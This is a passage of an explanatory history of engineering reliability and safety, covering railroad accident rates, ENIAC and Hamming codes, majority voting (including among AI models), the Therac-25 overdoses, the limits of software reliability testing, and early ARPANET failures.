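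The 1908 law was one of several changes. *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945* (Kim and Fishback, 1993) describes federal laws as raising employers' liability in stages. Also in 1908, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad whose equipment violated the Safety Appliance Act could not defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care.

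### The decline after 1910

Employee death rates fell steadily after 1910, and Aldrich attributes much of the decline to the higher cost of accidents. Large companies set up safety departments and committees of workers and managers. Savage reports that the Chicago and North Western Railway began the first railroad "Safety First" programme in 1910. The Overview gives the death rate per thousand employees as 2.5 in 1907, 1.0 in 1923 and 0.5 in 1931.

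The timing fits Aldrich's explanation, but other things changed in the same years:

- A 1907 law limited train crews to 16 hours of work at a stretch. The average railroad working week fell from 61 hours in 1916 to 49 in 1923, which would by itself cut deaths per worker by about a fifth if the risk per hour stayed the same.
- A 1911 law brought inspection to locomotive boilers, which the steamboat Acts had not covered. Deaths in locomotive boiler accidents fell from 86 in 1915 to 12 in 1935.
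- In 1918 the government required all large railroads to adopt safety programmes, so the spread of Safety First was not purely voluntary.

Some railroad men also cared about the cost of accidents before 1908. Richards, in *Railroad Accidents*, reported 10,017 deaths in the year to June 1904 and urged his colleagues to reduce the casualties and the "consequent loss to the companies". The Overview attributes much of the decline to the early safety laws. National death rates alone can't separate the effect of these laws from that of the cost of a death.

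Compulsory equipment did not always help. In 1922 the ICC ordered large railroads to install automatic train control, which applies the brakes if a driver passes a stop signal. Engineering Ethics Blog's *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020), a summary of Aldrich's book, reports that companies had spent $26 million on it by 1930 and that it made almost no difference to safety. Train control could prevent only a small share of accidents, unlike couplers, which had dealt with a task that killed men every week. During the Depression the ICC let many railroads remove it or cut it back.

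### The reversal after the mid-1950s

Railroad work kept getting safer for about 45 years, then became more dangerous. Savage gives employee deaths per billion hours worked, which reflects exposure better than deaths per worker because it accounts for shorter working hours. The rate fell from 395 in 1920 to 112 in 1960, then rose to 130 in 1970 and was 30% above its 1960 level by the early 1970s.

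In *Back on track*, Aldrich (2018) blames economic regulation for the reversal. Cars, trucks and aircraft took traffic from the railroads, and federal economic controls kept the railroads from competing effectively. As profits fell after the mid-1950s, safety worsened. According to Savage, this happened partly because struggling companies put off track repairs while the industry introduced larger freight cars. The rate of accidents caused by track defects doubled per ton-mile between 1966 and 1974.

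Congress gave federal officials power over all areas of railroad safety in 1970, but train accidents kept increasing. Between 1976 and 1980 it loosened economic regulation of the railroads, and accidents then fell sharply. Aldrich attributes the fall to competition and profit, because accidents were expensive and railroads could again afford to prevent them. He thinks safety rules mostly codified what the best companies already did.

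His explanation fits train accidents better than workers' deaths. Collisions and derailments per train-mile rose until 1979, then fell to about a quarter of that level by the mid-1990s, partly because railroads sorted fewer cars in yards, where most such accidents happen. But the employee death rate fell by 26% between 1970 and 1980, mostly before deregulation could have had much effect, and by 25% in the following decade. The new safety law may have helped workers even while the track was getting worse. Hagley's *Back on Track*, an introduction to an interview with Aldrich, credits both deregulation and federal safety oversight.

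More recently, most of the gains have levelled off and some trends have worsened, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Safer Railroading* (2021). Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) found that the Federal Railroad Administration had fully carried out only five of the 81 recommendations it received from federal accident investigators between 2015 and 2024.

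## Early computers: reliable machines from unreliable parts

The first electronic computers broke down every few hours or days, but a breakdown wasted computing time and almost never hurt anyone. Their history shows how quickly engineers could improve machines that failed often but did little harm. Engineers also developed two general remedies, error-correcting codes and majority voting, and people now use majority voting with AI models.

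### ENIAC's vacuum tubes

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army to calculate firing tables for artillery, and the university dedicated it in February 1946. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, while a radio had five or six. A vacuum tube is a glass bulb in which a heated electrode releases electrons, so that the tube can act as a fast switch. Tubes burned out much as light bulbs do, and a single bad one could stop a calculation or spoil its result.

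If a machine has n parts with the same constant hazard rate, and any failure stops it, the hazard rates add up:

mean time between stops = mean life of a part / n

In a 1989 interview published in *From ENIAC to Everyone* (Randall, 2006), ENIAC's chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, recalled that a tube failed about every two days. With 18,000 tubes, one stop every 48 hours implies that a tube in the flat middle part of the bathtub curve had about a 1 in 864,000 (48 × 18,000) chance of failing in any given hour. That rate corresponds to a mean life of 864,000 hours, or about 99 years, although no tube lasted that long. If the mean life had been 5,000 hours, ENIAC would have stopped about every 17 minutes.

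Records from the time show a less reliable ENIAC. The U.S. Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (1948) put the average run without a failure at "only a few hours". The Army's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* gives an average error-free run of 5.6 hours in 1955, when ENIAC produced good results for 113 of the 164 hours a week that its operators tried to run it. Tubes caused 90% of interruptions, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). If that share held in 1955, a tube stopped the machine about every 6.2 hours, which implies a mean tube life of only about 109,000 hours.

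The two estimates may count different things. Eckert was talking about tubes that failed outright, while the Army also had trouble with borderline tubes that went wrong once in a hundred or a thousand operations. Eckert was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, but the Computer History Museum gives a rate similar to his, one lost tube every day or two.

### How engineers kept ENIAC running

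ENIAC's designers ran its parts well below their rated current, voltage and power, which is the electrical equivalent of a large safety factor. The tubes ran cooler and lasted longer. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*, Eckert also chose tubes that had run long enough to show they were good but still had many hours left, to avoid the high failure rates at both ends of the bathtub curve.

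The circuits represented a digit by whether electrical pulses were present, not by the strength of a current, so a tube could weaken slightly without changing the number. Once technicians found a failed tube, they could swap its plug-in unit in seconds.

Operators left the power on because tubes failed most often while warming up or cooling down. One power cut could ruin four or five tubes, and the Army counted nine cuts in November and December 1947. Together they could have destroyed about 40 tubes, more than the 30 or so that would fail in two months at Eckert's rate. The Army later powered ENIAC from a generator driven by a heavy motor, whose momentum smoothed out fluctuations in the supply.

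In 1950 the Army began testing how long tubes lasted and compiling statistics on failures, which led to better tubes. It never solved the heat problem at its proving ground in Maryland, where warm, humid air shortened the tubes' lives. Its engineers eventually removed about 3,000 tubes.

Other machines of the mid-1950s show that the time between failures was only part of the problem. For every machine except Whirlwind, the last column is based on the assumption that failures caused all the lost time. *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System* (Rich, 1955) measured the Whirlwind figure over 244 failures.

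| Computer | Average run between failures | Share of time usable | Time lost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 5.6 hours | 69% | 2.5 hours |
| EDVAC | 8 hours | 79% | 2.2 hours |
| Ferranti Mark I | 2 hours | 90% | 14 minutes |
| Whirlwind | 10.6 hours | 96.5% | 23 minutes |

The Ferranti failed almost three times as often as ENIAC but was usable for much more of the time, because its operators got it running again quickly. EDVAC, built for the Army by the same university as ENIAC, ran longer between failures than ENIAC mainly because it had a fifth as many tubes. Its failure rate per tube was higher than ENIAC's.

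### Hamming's error-correcting codes

Better parts made errors rarer, but engineers also wanted machines that could keep working despite one. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, explained why computers needed this more than telephone exchanges did. A fault in an exchange might cause one wrong number while other calls went through. A computer sends its whole calculation through the same equipment repeatedly, so an undetected error invalidates the rest of the calculation.

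Richard Hamming worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had built computers from relays (electrically operated switches). Two of these machines had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three of the relays failed each day. The machines could detect an error, but they often abandoned the calculation when they did. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, Hamming left a long calculation running one weekend in 1947 and found on Monday that it had failed early on. He reasoned that if a machine could detect an error, it should also be able to locate and correct it.

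Computers store information as bits, each either 0 or 1. The simplest error check adds one bit to a group so that the count of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. Hamming's seven-bit code uses three overlapping checks of this kind. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits.

Take the data 1100. With the check bits added, the full code is 0111100. Suppose the fifth bit flips, so the machine reads 0111000. It repeats the three checks:

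| Check | Positions it covers | Bits read | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | fails |

The failed checks are numbered 1 and 4, which add up to 5, so the machine flips the fifth bit back. This works for every position because each belongs to a different combination of checks. Position 6, for example, belongs to checks 2 and 4.

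The code cannot correct two flipped bits. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the machine wrongly changes position 3. Hamming added an eighth bit that checks the whole group, which lets the machine detect a double error but not repair it.

If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance of two or more errors among seven bits is about 21p². For p = 1 in 1,000, that is about 1 in 48,000, while four unprotected data bits would contain an error about once in 250 readings. Larger groups need proportionally fewer check bits: four data bits need three, but 64 need only seven. The calculation fails if one fault tends to damage several bits in the same group, because the errors are then not independent.

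### Von Neumann's majority vote

Hamming's codes protect information while a machine stores or sends it, but a faulty circuit can still calculate a wrong answer, which is then stored accurately. EDVAC checked for this by doing its arithmetic in two units at once and halting if they disagreed. A disagreement between two units doesn't show which one is wrong, but with a third, a machine can take the majority answer and carry on.

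The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how much this helps. (He gave the work as lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956.) Suppose each unit gives a wrong answer with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two units are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

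3p² − 2p³

For p = 1%, the result is 0.0298%, so three units that are each wrong once in 100 times give a wrong majority about once in 3,400 times. Voting helps only if p is below one half, because when each unit is usually wrong, the majority is wrong more often than a single unit.

The formula assumes that the units fail independently and that the voter, the part that compares their answers, always works. If the voter itself fails 0.1% of the time, the system fails about 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voter. If the voter fails 1% of the time, as each unit does, the system is slightly less reliable than a single unit.

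Von Neumann proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, and each part with many copies, so that no single part decided the result. Further voting stages would repeatedly correct the minority of wires carrying the wrong signal. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes, in which each basic part failed 0.5% of the time, would need 14,000 copies of everything to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical with the parts then available.

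Voting can lose much of its benefit when failures are not independent. Suppose that each of three units still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a common cause, such as a power cut, that hits all three together. The common cause alone makes the majority fail 0.1% of the time, and other failures bring the total to about 0.12%. A single unit then fails about 8 times as often as the majority, compared with 34 times if the failures were independent. Voting among copies of the same software does not protect against errors in it, because every copy has the same errors.

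### Transistors and integrated circuits

Computer makers mostly avoided the thousands of copies in von Neumann's scheme because parts became much more reliable. Transistors replaced tubes in new computers from the late 1950s. Transistors had no heater to burn out and used much less power, which reduced the heat that had caused problems in ENIAC. Integrated circuits, which spread in the 1960s, put many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. This removed most of the separate joints between parts, such as the about five million soldered by hand in ENIAC.

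Engineers usually measure a chip's failure rate in failures per billion hours. On this scale, Eckert's figure for one tube is about 1,160, and the estimate from the 1955 records is about 9,200. As a rough guide, the rate for a whole chip was around 1,000 in the 1970s and 10 or fewer by the 1990s. If a chip with a million transistors has a rate of 10, each transistor is about 100 million times as reliable as one of Eckert's tubes. A machine with a million of those tubes would have stopped about every 52 minutes.

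The gain came fast because engineers could test parts in large numbers and knew how they failed. A machine with 18,000 tubes provides 49 tube-years of operating data in a day. At Eckert's failure rate, about 180 tubes fail each year, and engineers can examine them and replace each one cheaply. Boiler engineers had far fewer failures to study, and an explosion often destroyed the evidence. Computer users also had a direct reason to pay for reliability, because they lost working time whenever the machine stopped.

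### Voting among AI models

Users can also apply voting to AI by putting the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and taking the most common answer. The gain in reliability depends on whether the different models or repeated runs make different mistakes.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses this mathematically for questions with two possible answers. Its model treats each AI's success on a question as depending partly on a factor shared by all the AIs and partly on a factor of its own. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor. If each AI is wrong with probability e, then as the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches

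Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For AIs that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Correlation ρ | Error rate with unlimited voters |
|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a million voters could not cut the error rate to a third of its original level.

Measurements suggest that different models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so the errors that remain may be becoming more alike as models improve. Some of this agreement may arise because accurate models might both prefer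 a wrong answer that is nearly right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement would occur by chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. But a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

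Choosing models that differ from one another can slightly reduce the number of wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other, equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, wrong answers fell by about 0.9 per 100 questions. The largest fall, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. However, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test and got slightly fewer right.

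Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer can work better when its mistakes vary between attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this kind of voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. It also cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model's first answers become more accurate.

So far, voting among AI models has not come close to the 34-fold gain that von Neumann's formula gives for three independent units. For 98.4% of questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a reliable way to recognise the correct answer would have been much more useful than counting votes. In some work, such as computer-checked mathematics, a separate program can check the answers, and it need not share the models' mistakes.

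## Software that killed: the Therac-25 and the limits of testing

In October 1968 about 50 computing specialists met at Garmisch, West Germany, for a NATO conference on software. Transistors had made computers more dependable, but programs had grown so large that their makers often delivered them late, over budget and full of errors. IBM had spent some 5,000 person-years on OS/360, the operating system for its main line of computers. Some participants spoke of a "software crisis", though others thought the phrase exaggerated. The organisers chose the term "software engineering" to suggest that programmers needed the kind of theory and discipline that other engineers had. Two participants warned that errors in large programs could become a matter of life and death.

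### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons into a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times larger, because a metal filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread out the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used to aim the machine with a light while the beam was off. The main danger was that the full X-ray current would reach a patient with no filter in the way.

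*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated them, so little is known about how the maker wrote and checked the software. The maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built its earlier Therac-20 with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. One programmer developed the software over several years, partly from code for the older machines.

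In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, arguing that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but did not explain how it arrived at that figure.

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. A typical treatment was about 200 rads, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it.

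| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer | Possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose | Fast editing |
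| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died of the overdose | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications from the overdose | The counter |

### How fast typing caused an overdose

The clinic at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first serious accident. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a risk as high as 1 in 170 patients. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e". She returned to the bottom of the screen, saw that the beam was ready and turned it on.

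Her quick correction set off a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. This task should have kept checking for edits, but it cleared a flag too early and stopped checking after its first short delay.
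4. The operator changed the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds, so the task missed the change.
5. Another task read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam settings stayed at the X-ray level.

The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the program apparently never checked that the turntable matched the beam. After the machine fired, the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, though the operator had requested 202. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The console classed the fault as minor, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she couldn't hear or see the patient, and she gave him a second dose as he was getting up to find help.

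Operators had good reason to think such messages were harmless. Many were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. This operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

Three weeks later she made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner recount that he had to practise before he could type fast enough, and that AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until he told them the typing had to be fast. AECL's quality manager had told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant hours of use. Testers who typed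 slowly could have run the machine for far longer without finding the error.

The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, new students blew the machine's fuses up to three times a week because they edited prescriptions in unusual ways. But the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Comparing the two machines is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of the protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacked.

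### The counter that overflowed

A different error caused the overdose at Yakima in January 1987. While the machine prepared for a treatment, its program ran a setup routine several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check.

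The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero and the turntable was still in the mirror position. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place. AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value on each pass, so that it could never reach zero.

### AECL's assurances

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned the switches and told customers that the machine was now at least "five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times) safer. Canadian officials wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. A consultant to the clinic recommended an independent position sensor, but AECL did not install one at the time.

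When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, and the patient in Georgia had sued it. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed improvement in safety. After the first Tyler accident, AECL again said that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no other overdoses. The Tyler clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April, four days before the second accident there.

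AECL first responded to the editing error by telling users to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the danger. After the second Yakima accident, US and Canadian officials had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final repairs, in 1987, included a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse and an independent turntable sensor. These would protect patients even from undiscovered software errors. Leveson and Turner considered that protection more important than correcting any particular error.

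### What regulators and standards bodies changed

When the accidents began, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. Congress's auditors found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report too, much as Parliament had made it compulsory to report boiler explosions in Britain in 1882. In 1996 the FDA extended its manufacturing rules to cover the design of devices, including checks on their software.

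International standards followed, though the Therac-25 was only one of many causes. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998, covers safety-related electronic systems in general. It sets four levels of required reliability and recommends stricter development methods at each higher level. IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, came in 2006, 20 years after the deaths at Tyler. It required manufacturers to assume that software that could cause a hazard would fail with a probability of 100%. Under that rule, AECL could not have relied on its figure of 1 in 100 billion.

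### MacKenzie's count of deaths

In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist of technology Donald MacKenzie tried to count everyone who had died in computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992. He worked mainly from incidents that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected, and looked for further evidence on each. He divided the deaths by whether they came from physical faults, software errors or the way people and computers worked together.

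His total was about 1,100, give or take 1,000. He attributed about 92% of the deaths to human-computer interaction, 4% to physical faults and 3% to software errors. A few disasters account for much of the total. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misinterpreted the information from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, about a quarter of all the deaths he counted. Of the roughly 30 deaths from software errors, 28 occurred at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because its clock calculation had drifted by a third of a second over about 100 hours of running.

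The margin is wide because it is hard to decide which accidents are "computer-related" and to find the ones that nobody publicised. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. Accidents that killed one factory worker or one patient at a time are therefore probably underrepresented. The categories also overlap. At Tyler, a coding error made the overdose possible, but the meaningless error message led the operator to repeat it. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the specification, not in the code. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous software was. There is also no death rate, because nobody had measured how much people used computers in dangerous work.

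MacKenzie also asked why the toll was so low when experts had been warning about software for decades. One of his answers was that the warnings may have been "self-negating prophecies", because engineers who feared software kept it away from dangerous jobs or gave it hardware backups, which prevented the predicted deaths. Leveson had made a similar suggestion in her steam-engine paper. If they were right, the low toll shows that software was fairly safe when used cautiously, but is little evidence of what would happen without the caution. AECL seems to have wrongly assumed that its software's good record would continue without the same precautions. The older Therac machines had that record partly because their hardware blocked the software's errors, and AECL then removed much of that hardware.

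### How long a test would have to run

Aviation authorities require that catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

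They asked what a tester could conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant and the tester starts with no opinion about it, the chance of running another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours (about 114,000 years) without failing, it must already have run that long without a failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours would take three times as long. A tester who already had strong evidence that the software was reliable would need less time, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence, not the test.

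Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, a single failure would take about 10 billion hours to appear with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

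Correcting each error as it is found makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. The errors that show up most often are removed first, so each later correction takes longer to reach and achieves less. In one set of test data analysed by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A study of large IBM systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of six experimental programs and found that removing the last necessary error alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. A correction can also introduce a new error.

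Separately written versions of a program do not avoid the problem either. John Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions from one specification, then ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. One reason is that some inputs are harder, so different programmers tend to get them wrong. Even a very long test could miss rare shared failures. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test has about a 92% chance of never detecting it.

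Software may be extremely reliable, but these arguments show that nobody can demonstrate it by testing before people use it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic problem remained after nearly 20 years. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that checked the results. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the one proposed for a newer British reactor design was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion.

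### What critical software relies on instead

Since testing can't show that failure rates are low enough, regulators look at how engineers built the software. The aviation standard DO-178B specifies what developers must plan, review, test and document, but sets no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available ways of estimating them. Good practice probably reduces errors, but there is little evidence that it achieves very low failure rates. If a company has used one method on n projects and every product proved reliable enough, then with no other evidence, the estimated chance that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of falling short. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still did not agree on what following IEC 61508 proved about a system. At its strictest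 level, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing, but it acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

The other evidence is stronger when a program is simple. Ontario Hydro's shutdown program, for example, was small enough for its engineers to check mathematically. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proving a program meets its specification is practical only if engineers design the system with that in mind. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that no practical problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give near-complete assurance. In 2009 a team in Australia went much further, proving that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system, seL4, matched their specification. But a proof cannot show that the specification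 is right or that the hardware will work as assumed.

Software does not have to be as reliable if it has an independent backup. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure by running about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. If a separate, simple hardware system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two fail independently, both will fail together once in 10 million demands. That would have met the requirement at Sizewell B without proof that a complex program was nearly perfect.

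### Why machine learning fits these methods poorly

A conventional program follows rules that people wrote, so an inspector can compare the code with what its designers intended. In machine learning, developers train a system on examples, and the training process sets its internal numbers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, explains how this made computers much better at perception. Engineers had to choose which features of a picture earlier image-recognition systems would use, while deep learning finds useful features by itself. On a standard image-recognition test, the error rate fell from 26% to less than 3%.

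The same change removes much of what the older safety methods need. A process standard may require engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but no single part of a neural network corresponds to "recognise a pedestrian". No one can exactly define a pedestrian in terms of pixels either, so there is no complete specification to prove the system against. Engineers can inspect a small shutdown program line by line, but the networks are too large for that. Retraining can also change a network's behaviour in unexpected places, which makes it hard to build trust through a series of small changes to a proven design.

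Test results are also hard to apply to new conditions. The National Academies describe a 2023 drone race in which a system trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the course, what the system had learned did not carry over, and human champions easily outperformed it. Later systems may adapt better, but it can be hard to tell which differences from the test conditions will affect a learned system.

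Independent backup carries over best to AI, because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the main system works. A speed limiter can restrain a robot whatever its neural network does, just as the Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam whatever the operator typed. This works only where a simple device can detect the danger. A circuit can measure an excessive pulse of radiation, but no comparably simple device can detect an error in medical advice.

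## The early internet: collapses, worms and slow repair

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network that the US Department of Defense set up in 1969. For two decades most of its users were researchers, so a failure interrupted their work but rarely put anyone in danger. Engineers fixed some of the early failures within months. Other weaknesses have lasted for decades, either because attackers kept finding new ways to exploit them or because fixing them required thousands of organisations to act.

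### The ARPANET outage of October 1980

Small computers called IMPs (interface message processors) carried the ARPANET's traffic. Each IMP sent a status message about its connections and their delays at least once a minute. The other IMPs passed the message on until they all had a copy, and they used it to choose routes.

Each IMP numbered its messages from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so message 2 could be newer than message 60. An IMP treated message n as newer than message m if

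n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32

On 27 October 1980, almost every IMP lost contact with the others for several hours. Rosen and his colleagues at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman found the IMPs' memories full of copies of three messages from a single IMP (Rosen, 1981, *Vulnerabilities of network control protocols*). The messages were identical except for their numbers, which were 44, 40 and 8, or 101100, 101000 and 001000 in binary. Faulty hardware had probably dropped one bit from 44 to make 40, and another to make 8.

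By the rule above, 44 is newer than 40 (a difference of 4), 40 is newer than 8 (32), and 8 is newer than 44 (36). Whichever message an IMP held, one of the other two looked newer. The IMP accepted that one and sent it to its neighbours, so the three messages circulated without end and took up most of the IMPs' processing time.

Restarting one IMP did not help, because its neighbours sent it the bad messages again. The engineers found a fix within an hour, which was to make every IMP ignore messages from the one that had first sent the bad ones. That IMP was out of service anyway. Installing the fix took several more hours, because the IMPs had no staff on site and the engineers could control them only through the failed network.

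The designers had tried to guard against dropped bits. Each message carried a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect changes, but the IMPs did not protect the tables they used to rebuild a message before resending it. The hardware had its own check, but the engineers had turned it off because it raised too many false alarms and halted the machine each time.

The permanent repair changed "≤" to "<" in the rule, so that 40 no longer counted as newer than 8. The next generation of IMPs would also correct single-bit errors, as Hamming's codes do. Rosen warned that related problems could still occur, and wanted an alarm for any program using too much of an IMP's capacity.

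### The congestion collapse of October 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A 1,000-character email that had taken a quarter of a second would now take more than three minutes. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced the problem to the way computers re-sent data.

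A computer on the internet divides data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender resends the packet. On a busy network, packets wait in queues, so an acknowledgement may be late even though nothing is lost. The sender then adds a second copy to the queue, which delays everyone's packets and causes more timers to run out. If a link can carry 100 packets a second and every packet crosses it four times, only 25 new packets get through each second.

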